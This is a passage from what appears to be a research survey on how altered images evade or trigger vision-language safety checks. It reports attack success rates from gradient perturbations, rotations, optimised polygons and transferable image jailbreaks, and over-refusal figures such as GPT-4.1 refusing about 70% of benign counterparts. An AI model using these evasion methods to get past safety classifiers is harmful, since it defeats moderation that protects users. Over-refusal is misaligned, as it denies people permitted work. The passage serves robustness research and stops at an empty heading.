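Trying more sets of random polygons can only raise the worst-case evasion rate, so testers should fix the number of sets in advance and report the average rate for a single set alongside the worst case.

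## What happens to safety classifiers and refusals

Most of the experiments so far scored object labels or multiple-choice answers. Fewer studies have altered images and then recorded the result of a safety check. In some of these, an altered image passed a check that had flagged the original. In others, the alteration made a model refuse more often.

### UnsafeBench on unaltered images

To build UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords for unsafe content to search LAION-5B, a set of images from web pages, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, mostly from Stable Diffusion. They found 12,932 images and dropped 2,786 that they could not judge. The remaining 10,146 consist of 6,098 safe images and 4,048 unsafe ones in 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam.

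Two annotators labelled each image, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of the classifiers' errors are therefore probably on images that people disagreed about.

Four of the five conventional classifiers (Q16, MultiHeaded, SD_Filter and NSFW_Detector) use features from CLIP. The fifth, NudeNet, is a convolutional network trained from scratch on labelled images. Qu and colleagues built three more classifiers on the vision-language models LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. They queried each model about every image with three prompts, used a small language model to sort the replies into safe, unsafe or uncertain, and took the majority verdict.

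They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged images that are unsafe, with recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4V scored 0.709 overall, InstructBLIP 0.559 and LLaVA 0.549. A classifier that flagged every image would have an F1 score of 0.57 (precision 0.40, recall 1), so the two open models did slightly worse than that by this measure. GPT-4V's score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording of the prompt.

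F1 can also obscure whether a classifier misses unsafe images or flags safe ones, a difference that matters to operators. On hateful images, Q16 had a higher F1 score than GPT-4V (0.533 versus 0.423) but missed 30.6% of the hateful images, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4V. GPT-4V scored lower because it flagged 42.5% of the safe images in that category, while Q16 flagged 16.6%. Both missed 58 of the same hateful images, including some with neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

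### Noise and optimised perturbations in UnsafeBench

For the robustness test, Qu and colleagues drew 500 images that a classifier had judged correctly, altered them and counted how many it still got right. They repeated the draw three times. The changes were Gaussian noise and three kinds of perturbation computed from the classifier's gradients (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool). Every change stayed within 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. They left out GPT-4V because its gradients aren't available.

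The table shows robust accuracy. The first four numeric columns are for the web images. The last two give the average of the three optimised methods for each source, calculated from the published results.

| Classifier | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Optimised, web images | Optimised, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% | 22% | 14% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% | 34% | 21% |
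| SD_Filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 22% | 14% |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 34% | 26% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 7% | 5% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% | 65% | 57% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% | 42% | 51% |

The near-perfect scores under noise are weak evidence of robustness, because noise of at most 2.5 levels is barely visible and mostly averages out within a patch. LLaVA still got 5.5% of the images wrong, though some of those errors may be chance variation between runs.

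Qu and colleagues attribute the classifiers' ranking to pretraining. NudeNet was trained on 160,000 labelled images, while CLIP was trained on 400 million images with captions. LLaVA adds a large language model to a CLIP encoder. An encoder trained on more varied images should react less to irrelevant pixel patterns. A small decision layer on top of it benefits from this robustness without having to learn it from a much smaller safety dataset.

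The results only partly support this. PGD changed nearly every classification by the four CLIP-based models, so pretraining helped them only against the other two methods. NudeNet also differs from them in architecture, so a fair test would train the same network with and without the large dataset.

The vision-language models may also have done better partly because they are harder to attack. A perturbation only has to raise the error of a yes-or-no decision in a conventional classifier, but it has to steer a written reply to the opposite verdict in LLaVA and InstructBLIP. LLaVA's results suggest that the search for such perturbations was incomplete. Under the same limit, DeepFool changed 54% of its verdicts and PGD only 29%, so PGD missed successful perturbations for at least a quarter of the images. The reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better search could lower.

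These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current products. More recently, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that simple changes to an image could switch its verdict from unsafe to safe at all three commercial moderation services they tested, even though the content stayed recognisable.

### Why AI-generated images were harder

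Several classifiers did worse on AI-generated images even before anyone altered them. The clearest comparison is in the sexual category, which seven of the eight classifiers cover.

| Classifier | Source of its safety training images | F1, web images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Web images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real photographs | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| SD_Filter | Not disclosed | 0.833 | 0.727 |
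| MultiHeaded | AI-generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | No specific safety training for this task | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | Not disclosed | 0.866 | 0.827 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and did better on them. This pattern is consistent with a mismatch between training and test images. The comparison isn't exact, because F1 also depends on the share of unsafe images, which was higher overall in the AI-generated set (44% against 36%).

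Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by content and found that many of the generated ones had an artistic style and many were grids of smaller pictures. To test whether these features mattered, they made painted and grid versions of real photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly. They removed any versions whose content had changed, which left only 17 originals and 153 variants. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grid finer. A finer grid leaves fewer pixels for each picture, so the errors on grids may have come from the small detail as much as from the layout.

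Training data explains the robustness results less well. Under optimised perturbations, every classifier except InstructBLIP did worse on generated images than on real ones, including MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images. Qu and colleagues found that the conventional classifiers tended to be less confident about generated images, so a smaller perturbation could change their classification. Low confidence was probably not the only cause, because NSFW_Detector's median confidence was similar for real and generated images, yet the same perturbation raised its error more on generated ones.

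### Refusals in DUAL-Bench

In DUAL-Bench, by contrast, altered images often made models more likely to refuse. Ren and colleagues tested 18 models on harmful written instructions from 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate speech, self-harm, privacy violations and weapons. Each category has 100 harmful instructions, each with a benign counterpart. Every instruction, harmful or benign, has one original image and five altered versions, for a total of 14,400 images.

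Ren and colleagues give cropping and resizing as examples of mild changes, but the five they finally used were a photographic background, a noisy background, a slight rotation of the text, smaller type and a translation into Chinese. Smaller type is the closest of these to resizing.

The models differed widely on the unaltered harmful images. The last column below gives over-refusal, which leaves out safe completions.

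| Model | Refusals, as first counted | Safe completions | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.3% | 0.7% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 35.7% | 0.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 20.1% | 5.6% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9% | 3.2% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

The refusal rate on wholly benign images stayed below 2% for every model except Llama 4 Scout, which had a rate of 12.7%. In many of the cases counted as refusals for Scout, the model tried to carry out the instruction in the picture instead of describing it, and the judges treated this as failing to answer.

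Most of the five changes, including rotation, raised the refusal rate on harmful images by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered the rate of direct answers by 5% to 15%. GPT-4.1's refusals rose from 70% to 82% when the instruction appeared on a noisy background. Ren and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have included noisy images, which taught the model to associate noise with harm. This is a guess, since GPT-4.1's training data is not public.

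In preliminary tests on five models, rotation alone had little effect on how well four of them did the task, changing their scores on harmful images by at most three points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.70 to 0.86 on harmful images and from 0.92 to 0.99 on benign ones. Tilting the text is unlikely to make it easier to read, so this rise probably reflects variation between runs or samples. Ren and colleagues excluded mirroring and flipping the text because it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on benign images from 0.99 to 0.15.

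Safe completion was the least stable kind of reply. GPT-5-Nano produced the most safe completions and also varied the most when the images changed, while the larger models varied less. Mistral Small, which also produced some safe completions at the start, got much worse. These numbers are small. A rate of 4% on 1,200 harmful images is only 48 replies, so a change in a dozen of them would look large as a proportion.

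GPT-4.1's refusal rate moved by more than 25 points across the changes, while the GPT-5 family's moved by less than 5 on average. Ren and colleagues conclude from this that models with high refusal rates have less robust safety alignment, but GPT-5's rate may look stable mainly because the model almost never refused. A rate close to zero has little room to fall, and the same underlying shift moves it by fewer points. GPT-4.1's rise from 70% to 82% roughly doubles the odds of a refusal, but doubling the odds for GPT-5 would move its rate only from 2.8% to about 5%.

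### Ambiguous answers about private images

Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, asked models whether images were likely to contain private information. This task has the same form as more usual safety checks, because the model must sort images into two classes and missing the sensitive class has serious consequences. They tested LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5-Vision and MiniCPM, which date from 2023 and 2024.

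The robustness test applied JPEG compression, brightness shifts and two kinds of random noise to PrivacyAlert, a set of 1,796 photographs, a quarter of them private. LLaVA always answered yes or no, but Phi-3.5-Vision sometimes wrote a longer reply with no clear verdict. It did this for 127 images (7.07%) when they were unaltered and 601 (33.46%) under the strongest Gaussian noise. JPEG compression did not make such replies more common.

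A two-class test must assign each of these ambiguous answers to one class. Baia and colleagues tried two extreme rules, one counting them all as "private" and the other counting them all as "public". The table shows the effect on unaltered PrivacyAlert images.

| Model and measure | Ambiguous counts as private | Ambiguous counts as public |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision, private images found | 42.9% | 25.8% |
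| Phi-3.5-Vision, accuracy | 78.7% | 77.2% |
| MiniCPM, private images found | 82.4% | 5.1% |
| MiniCPM, accuracy | 26.5% | 75.7% |

MiniCPM gave no clear verdict on 88% of the images with this prompt, so whether it appeared to flag nearly everything or nearly nothing depended entirely on the scoring rule. The rule barely affected Phi-3.5-Vision's accuracy, but it did change the model's recall on private images. The percentages imply that 77 of its 127 ambiguous answers (61%) were about private images, which make up only a quarter of the set. An ambiguous answer was therefore a useful sign that an image might be private.

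The rule for counting ambiguous answers matters even more after images are altered. Suppose a check flags 100 private images, and after noise is added it still flags 60, clears 10 and gives ambiguous answers about 30. The evasion rate is 10% if ambiguous answers count as "private" and 40% if they count as "public". Baia and colleagues used the "private" rule in their robustness test and acknowledge that it made Phi-3.5-Vision look more robust than it was. Their general conclusion that vision-language models are robust to these changes holds better for LLaVA than for Phi-3.5-Vision.

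Some answers counted as ambiguous because of their format. The rule checked for a plain "yes" or "no", so a sentence clearly saying that an image contained no private information could fail. Noise also made Phi-3.5-Vision's replies more descriptive in at least one example, so part of the rise to 33.46% could come from longer replies rather than greater doubt. Reporting ambiguous answers as a third outcome would avoid having to choose a rule, and having people read a sample would show how many were really undecided.

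LLaVA mostly erred by calling public images private. Heavy salt noise, which adds bright specks, changed its answer to "private" on many public images. Images it had correctly called private nearly always kept that label. LLaVA already called more than half of the unaltered images private, so noise pushed it further towards its usual answer. This resembles Qwen3-VL-2B's drift towards "no" on altered images in the tests by Wani and colleagues.

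### Scores close to the threshold

A verdict can change while the content stays recognisable for at least three reasons, and they call for different repairs. Write s(x) for the risk score a check gives to an image x, x′ for the altered image and t for the threshold. A flagged image gets through when

s(x) − s(x′) > s(x) − t

An altered image gets past the check when the alteration lowers its score by more than its original margin above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop of 0.15 lets through an image that scored 0.6 but not one that scored 0.9. If most failures had small margins, the check may be responding normally to a small disturbance in borderline cases.

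Two findings support this explanation. Qu and colleagues found lower confidence for images with successful perturbations, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers that changed under small alterations were more often wrong to begin with. The confidence scores count as evidence only if they come from the unaltered images, because a perturbation that stops just past the threshold leaves a low-confidence verdict however confident the original verdict was.

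We can test this explanation by grouping flagged images by their original margin above the threshold and comparing the share the classifier misses in each group after the images are altered. If nearly all the missed images had small margins, lowering the threshold by the typical drop in score should catch most of them, but it would also flag more harmless images. If the classifier also misses images with large margins, closeness to the threshold doesn't fully explain the failures.

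### Gaps in safety training

Safety training usually covers fewer kinds of image than general training. A model may have seen paintings, tilted photographs and collages of ordinary things while learning to describe images, but mostly upright photographs while learning which images to flag. It could then recognise a weapon in a painting or tilted photograph but fail to flag it.

The opposite results for NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded support this, as does the 2025 finding that models may understand shuffled harmful inputs but refuse them less often. The image-obfuscation benchmark of Stimberg and colleagues also supports this, because training helped most with changes similar to those in the training set.

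Qu and colleagues also trained new classifiers on 80% of the UnsafeBench images and tested them on five other datasets. A simple decision layer on CLIP scored 0.859 on the held-out part of UnsafeBench but averaged only 0.752 on the other datasets. A fine-tuned LLaVA scored 0.844 on the held-out part and averaged 0.836 on the others. The simple layer may have fitted UnsafeBench too closely, although the other datasets also define unsafe content differently.

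Fine-tuning also raised LLaVA's average robust accuracy. Across noise and the three optimised methods, the fine-tuned model averaged 95.2% on UnsafeBench images, while the original averaged 72.5% on web images and 66.6% on generated ones. None of the training images contained these perturbations, so the gain cannot come from training on them. Fine-tuning may have moved scores further from the threshold, which would fit the previous explanation better.

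A direct test is to fine-tune two copies of the same guard, one on altered images with safety labels and the other on the same number of unaltered images with safety labels. If only the first copy improves on new images altered the same way, the original safety training didn't adequately cover that alteration. If both improve equally, the guard needed more safety examples, altered or not.

### Separate features for recognition and refusal

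A model may also use one set of internal features to recognise harmful content and another to trigger a refusal. An image could then activate the first set without activating the second strongly enough for the model to refuse.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They tested ten open models with 472 harmful topics, eight image conditions and three kinds of text request: an openly harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral request for the steps of the activity in the picture. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models.

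| Model | Harmful request, blank image | Unrelated question, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.5% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.3% | 17.5% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 91.2% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 71.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

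Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the user's words. The low rates in the second column of figures are appropriate, because refusing an unrelated harmless question would be over-refusal. The neutral request is a fairer test, since only the image makes it harmful. With that request, every model refused less often when the harm was in a picture than when it was in writing. Some of this gap may arise because a picture of an activity can be less specific than a sentence naming it, which makes the activity harder to recognize.

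Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the neutral requests with harmful pictures, but its "thinking" variant, which reasons before answering, refused 50.8%. The two versions probably recognise much the same things, so the gap more likely comes from how they respond to a picture than from how well they recognise it.

Li and colleagues also looked inside the models. They could capture the safety signal from text with about five directions in the space of internal vectors, while the signal from images needed at least 50. A direction here is a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes one group of inputs from another. *V-DEAL* (2026), a study of harmful video, calculates a refusal direction in each layer as

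w = (μ_refuse − μ_other) / ‖μ_refuse − μ_other‖

where μ_refuse is the average internal vector for inputs the model refuses and μ_other the average for the rest. Projecting the vector for a new input onto w gives a refusal score. Harmful video paired with a benign question tended to score higher than a benign question in text alone, so the models had registered the harm to some degree. But the score usually stayed below that for an openly harmful question in text.

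*HARC* (2026) makes a similar comparison in text-only language models. It measures the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions and finds that they diverge in some layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they diverge most in the late layers. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without moving equally far towards refusing it. None of these three studies tested rotated, shuffled or partly covered still images, so they make the explanation plausible for such images but don't confirm it.

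### Separating the explanations in one experiment

All three explanations assume that the model can still read the altered image, which needs checking first. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that rotating pictures of text made some models less likely to comply with harmful requests, but this may be because the models read the text less accurately rather than because they became safer.

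Researchers could ask the model to describe each image, then give the same model only the description. The image and the description would each come with the same neutral request, and human judges would confirm that the description mentions the harmful content. If the model refuses the request when given the description but not when given the image, it recognised the harmful content in the image but failed to refuse.

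Comparing altered and unaltered images would narrow down the cause. If refusal and recognition use separate features, the gap between description and image should already appear with ordinary upright photographs. If the cause is incomplete safety training, that gap should be small for those photographs and grow once the style becomes unfamiliar. If the cause is scores close to the threshold, most failures should be images that the check only just flagged before they were altered.

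The answer may differ from one change to another, so each needs its own comparison.

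## Comparison with optimised adversarial perturbations

In the UnsafeBench tests, Gaussian noise changed almost none of the conventional classifiers' predictions, while gradient-based perturbations with the same pixel limit changed most of them. The two differed only in how the testers chose the pixel changes. Testers can also choose rotations and polygon overlays either at random or by search, so the same mathematics covers simple changes and optimised perturbations.

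### A common framework

Let f be a model, x an image, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. An optimised perturbation is an approximate solution to

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ holds the amount added to each pixel value, ‖δ‖ is a norm that measures the size of δ, and ε is the limit on that size. Two common norms are L∞, the largest change to any single value, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

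For a change such as rotation, the corresponding problem is

max L(f(T(x)), y) over all T in 𝒯

where 𝒯 is a set of transformations, such as all rotations of up to 30 degrees or the 24 orders of a 2 by 2 shuffle.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, use one expression for both:

x′ = A(x, δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A is a type of image change, and δ is its adjustable settings. If A adds δ to the pixels, the result is the first problem. If A rotates the image by δ degrees or draws polygons in the colours δ, the result is the second problem, where the limit applies to the settings instead of the pixels.

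A gradient search needs the transformation A to be smooth, so that a slightly different setting gives a slightly different image. Rotation is smooth because a turn of 10.1 degrees looks almost the same as a turn of 10. Shuffling is not, because two blocks either have swapped places or haven't. The nearest equivalent to shuffling in Kaufmann and colleagues' collection slides each block by an adjustable distance.

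### Random draws and searches

A random draw from the set tests a model on a typical change, while a search tests it on the worst change that the search can find. The gap between the two results depends heavily on how many settings are adjustable. Rotation has only one, the angle, so a tester can find the worst of the 360 whole-degree angles by trying them all, without using gradients. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 adjustable values, too many to try every combination.

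In a simplified model, a safety score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, and every weight has size a, some positive and some negative. Randomly moving each value up or down by ε changes the score by about εa√d, because most of the contributions cancel. Moving every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score changes it by εad, because nothing cancels. The second change is √d times as large, which is about 388 times for this image. Real networks aren't weighted sums, so 388 is not a prediction, but the calculation explains how random noise can be harmless at a value of ε where an optimised perturbation reverses nearly every verdict.

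Repeating the random draw helps little. In the simplified model, the best of 1,000 draws would typically move the score about three times as far as a single draw, which is still less than 1% of the maximum. In a similar comparison on real networks, Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy was 74.1% after a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% after a gradient search.

A tester can come close to the true worst-case evasion rate for rotations and small shuffles by trying most of the options, but the measured worst case for pixel perturbations depends on the quality of the search, as with LLaVA in UnsafeBench.

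### Why pixel norms miss geometric changes

A small L∞ limit, such as 8/255 per pixel value, almost always leaves the picture looking the same to people, so the test hardly needs a legibility control. Such a limit only works for changes that don't move the image content.

On a 224-pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, the largest L2 distance that this limit allows is

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2

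A rotated copy typically differs from the original at nearly every location. If the root-mean-square difference is 0.3, the distance is

0.3 × √150,528 ≈ 116

The rotation is therefore more than nine times as far away as the largest allowed perturbation, though a person sees the same content.

Raising the limit to 116 would allow the rotation, but it would also allow images with no content at all. If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 around their average colour, its L2 distance from a flat rectangle of that colour is only 0.25 × 388 = 97. Covering a 40 × 40 pixel symbol with a patch that differs from it by 0.5 per value gives a distance of about 35, much less than rotating the whole picture, even though the symbol is completely hidden.

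Limiting the settings avoids this problem, since "at most 30 degrees" describes a rotation better than any pixel distance does. But 30 degrees of rotation and 30% opacity have no common scale, so testers who compare different kinds of change have to match them in some other way. The natural choice is the share of images that people can still recognise.

### Polygons with optimised colours

Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-UA, lies between the two kinds because its changes are easy to see but also optimised. It grew out of a paper they first released in 2019. It has 19 kinds of change, 18 of them new, and eight form the core test. It is meant to measure how models perform on changes that their developers did not train them for, so the rules forbid training on any of the changes in the test.

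One of the eight, Kaleidoscope, overlays randomly coloured polygons. The search then adjusts the colour inside each polygon and the brightness of the pixels along its border, within a limit. The effect of the polygons can therefore be separated from the effect of optimising them. Kaufmann and colleagues tested four image classifiers on 1,000 images with random polygons, polygons optimised against one of the other three classifiers, and polygons optimised against the classifier being tested. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

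| Model | Unaltered | Random polygons | Optimised against another model | Optimised against this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 6.3% | 5.4–5.8% | 4.3% |
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 47.7% | 46.8–48.0% | 4.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 60.7% | 58.2–60.0% | 3.5% |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 71.1% | 10.2% | 10.7–10.8% | 5.1% |

Random polygons alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy so much that optimising them could add few further failures. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny kept much more of its accuracy under random polygons, and most of its loss came from optimisation.

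The fourth column is nearly identical to the third. Polygons optimised against one model did about as much harm to another as random polygons did, and the differences are small enough to be chance on 1,000 images. Averaged over all eight kinds of change, those optimised against other models did more damage, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy to between 37% and 43%, compared with 56% for random changes. Kaufmann and colleagues write that such transferred changes consistently did more damage than unoptimised ones, but this isn't true of polygons. A tester who can't obtain a model's gradients may therefore learn as much from random polygons as from polygons optimised against a substitute.

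The search in this experiment seems to have been weaker than in the main benchmark, where optimised polygons reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.0%. A stronger search might find polygons that transfer better, or it might fit them more closely to the first model and make them transfer worse.

### Legibility of the optimised images

Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether people could recognise the altered images. Four raters each chose a label for every image, and the majority choice was correct for 95.4% of unaltered images and 93.0% of images with optimised polygons. Accuracy averaged 91.2% across all eight kinds of alteration and was lowest, at 80.2%, for one that cuts the picture into bars and shifts their colours.

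Raters could also mark an image as too corrupted, but the instructions asked them to avoid this option unless necessary and told them that one of the labels was certainly present. Both instructions would encourage guessing, so the true share of legible images may be somewhat lower than reported. Any plausible correction would still leave people above the classifiers. The best model in the main results, DINOv2 ViT-large, scored 46.2% with optimised polygons.

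### Robustness to one kind of change

Adversarial training helped against the type of perturbation used in training but did little against polygons. In the main results, a ConvNeXt network trained on small pixel perturbations kept 58.0% accuracy under such perturbations but only 2.5% under optimised polygons. DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, scored 15.3% under the pixel perturbations and 46.2% under the polygons.

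DINOv2's 15.3% accuracy under pixel perturbations was an artefact of the basic search method used to find them. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran a stronger set of searches, its accuracy fell to 0.0% at every perturbation limit they tried, while that of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8% at a limit of 4/255. DINOv2's 46.2% on polygons came from the same basic method, so it is an upper bound. Its lead over other models on polygons is more credible than the exact figure, because it also had the lowest failure rates under the unoptimised masks of Zimmerli and colleagues.

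An average over several kinds of change can also hide how rarely a network withstands all of them. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results for 12 kinds, including Kaleidoscope. A network trained against L2-limited perturbations classified 44% of images correctly on average, but only 0.1% correctly under all 12.

That figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the share of images classified correctly under all 12 kinds of change can't exceed the lowest single result, and the network was right on just 0.8% under one kind, a smooth warp. The result for the network trained with an L∞ limit is more informative. Its lowest single result was 6.3%, but it was right under all 12 kinds on only 1.3% of images, so different changes must have caused errors on different images.

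### Voronoi patterns and their colours

A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into straight-edged cells, each containing the points closest to one of a set of centres. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, colours these cells from a fixed palette to resemble military camouflage. A search then moves the centres to make detectors less confident that a person is present. The study concerns person detectors, not vision-language models, but it is useful here because it changes the shapes and keeps the colours fixed, the reverse of Kaleidoscope.

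The reference patterns had the same number of cells and the same palette as the optimised ones but were not optimised. The researchers scored the detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the detector finds more people, locates them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. On computer-generated people whose clothing carried the patterns, average precision was between 0.59 and 0.70 for the reference patterns, depending on the palette, and between 0.26 and 0.29 for the optimised ones. The gap was much smaller on real photographs with the patterns pasted over people, where average precision was 0.45 for the reference patterns and 0.39 to 0.42 for the optimised ones.

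The researchers then recoloured the optimised patterns with a different palette, keeping every cell in place. The detector did about as well as it had against the reference patterns. Changing only one colour had a much smaller effect, at most about 0.17. The arrangement of cells therefore had little effect without the colours for which the search had arranged them.

Similarly, training on polygons transfers poorly to new colours. A new palette changes the direction in which every cell moves the tokens beneath it, so there is no reason to expect a layout that worked with the old colours to work with the new ones.

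The Voronoi patterns transferred between models, unlike the optimised polygons in ImageNet-UA. Patterns computed on a single detector lowered average precision by about 0.37 on average across a group of related detectors. This may be because the detectors were all versions of YOLO trained on the same photographs, whereas the ImageNet-UA comparison used four quite different networks. Another possible reason is that the Voronoi search looked for a pattern that worked on many images, while Kaleidoscope adjusts its colours to each image separately. A pattern that has to work on thousands of images can't depend on the peculiarities of one image, so it may also depend less on the peculiarities of one model.

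### Transfer between vision-language models

Transfer matters for closed commercial models because outsiders can't compute their gradients. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models and found that images optimised to defeat one model's refusals had little or no effect on other models, except closely related ones. They noted that this did not prove transfer impossible.

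The result was surprising because optimised perturbations often transfer between image classifiers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation based on where a change enters the model. Consider a network that turns an image x into an internal vector φ(x) and takes a weighted sum of its entries:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Two networks can compute the same function with different internal vectors. Suppose one has vectors φ(x) and weights w, and the other has vectors Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any change to an image changes both outputs equally.

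A change δ made directly to the internal vector is different. It shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, and the two match only if Q happens to line up with w in the right way. When Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the most damaging change for the first network, the effect on the second is, on average, a fraction of about

√(2/(πH))

of the effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

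Gupta and colleagues argue that for a vision-language model, text is the real input, and an image is more like a change to the internal vectors. The language model receives vectors from a projector rather than pixels, and each vision-language model has its own projector. In their experiments, optimised images that worked on one model also worked on another only when the two models' vectors after the projector were closely aligned.

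However, the proof is not conclusive for images, because pixels are also input. If two vision-language models computed the same function of the image and the text, the first half of the proof would apply, and a changed image would affect both equally. The failed transfers therefore imply that the models respond differently to unusual images, even if they give similar answers about ordinary ones. Differences between projectors could reasonably explain this, but the proof assumes those differences without showing that they exist.

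More recent work has found transfer under other conditions. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders, all trained to resist perturbations, and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. Perturbations transferred well between models with CLIP-based encoders but only to a limited extent between encoder families. Sharing a language model made little difference to transfer.

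This appears to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that a shared encoder didn't help, but the two studies set different goals. To cause any error, an attack only has to make the encoder misrepresent the picture, and models with similar encoders may well misrepresent it in similar ways. Overcoming a refusal depends on much more than the encoder, because the language model has to produce a particular kind of reply. Attacking a classifier or guard model that returns one of two labels is closer to the first case. If an operator builds a guard and an answering model on related encoders, the same perturbed image should therefore cause errors in both more often than if the encoders were unrelated.

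*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) says earlier methods transferred poorly because they overfit to the model on which they were computed, and claims that its own attack transfers well to current commercial models. The 2024 transfer failures therefore do not guarantee that a closed system is safe from such attacks today.

### Access, visibility, transfer and strength

The table compares the two kinds of change on the properties that matter most to someone designing a test.

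| | Simple changes | Optimised perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | None: Zimmerli and colleagues applied their masks without any information about the model | Usually gradients: Kaufmann and colleagues allow full access to the model under test |
| Visibility | Obvious, though people still recognised over 93% of the masked pictures (Zimmerli and colleagues) | From barely visible, at 1% of the pixel range (Qu and colleagues), to obvious coloured polygons (Kaufmann and colleagues) |
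| Transfer to other models | Nothing to transfer, but the damage varies: accuracy under random polygons was 6% to 61% (Kaufmann and colleagues) | Good within the CLIP family, limited between families (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*) |
| Survival of compression and resizing | A quarter turn remains a quarter turn at any size, and PaliGemma's resizing to a square doesn't undo it | Depends on the method: one test in ImageNet-UA computes its perturbation inside the JPEG format (Kaufmann and colleagues) |
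| Strength of effect | About 10 points on MMBench for a vertical flip (Saxena and colleagues) | At least 99.8% of verdicts changed in five conventional safety classifiers by one method (Qu and colleagues) |

The row on compression and resizing has the weakest support, because neither cell is based on a direct comparison. Shrinking an image from 448 to 224 pixels per side by averaging combines every four pixels into one. By a rough calculation, this reduces changes that vary independently from pixel to pixel to about half their original magnitude, while a polygon 100 pixels wide becomes 50 pixels wide and keeps its colour except at the border. Optimised perturbations probably weaken by an amount between these two, since neighbouring values may change together.

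JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually most heavily for the fine ones. This rounding may remove faint, fine perturbations, but a perturbation computed in terms of those same amounts can survive it. In the ImageNet-UA results, such a perturbation reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.0%. A test in which compression removes a perturbation therefore shows only that this particular perturbation was fragile. The same caution applies to defences that use random changes to disrupt optimised perturbations.

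The two strength figures are not directly comparable, because one measures lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the other measures the share of yes-or-no verdicts that were reversed. Random changes can also have large effects. Random polygons lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 69 points, a larger drop than many optimised attacks within a tight pixel limit would cause in a well-defended network.

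### Whether real adversaries optimise

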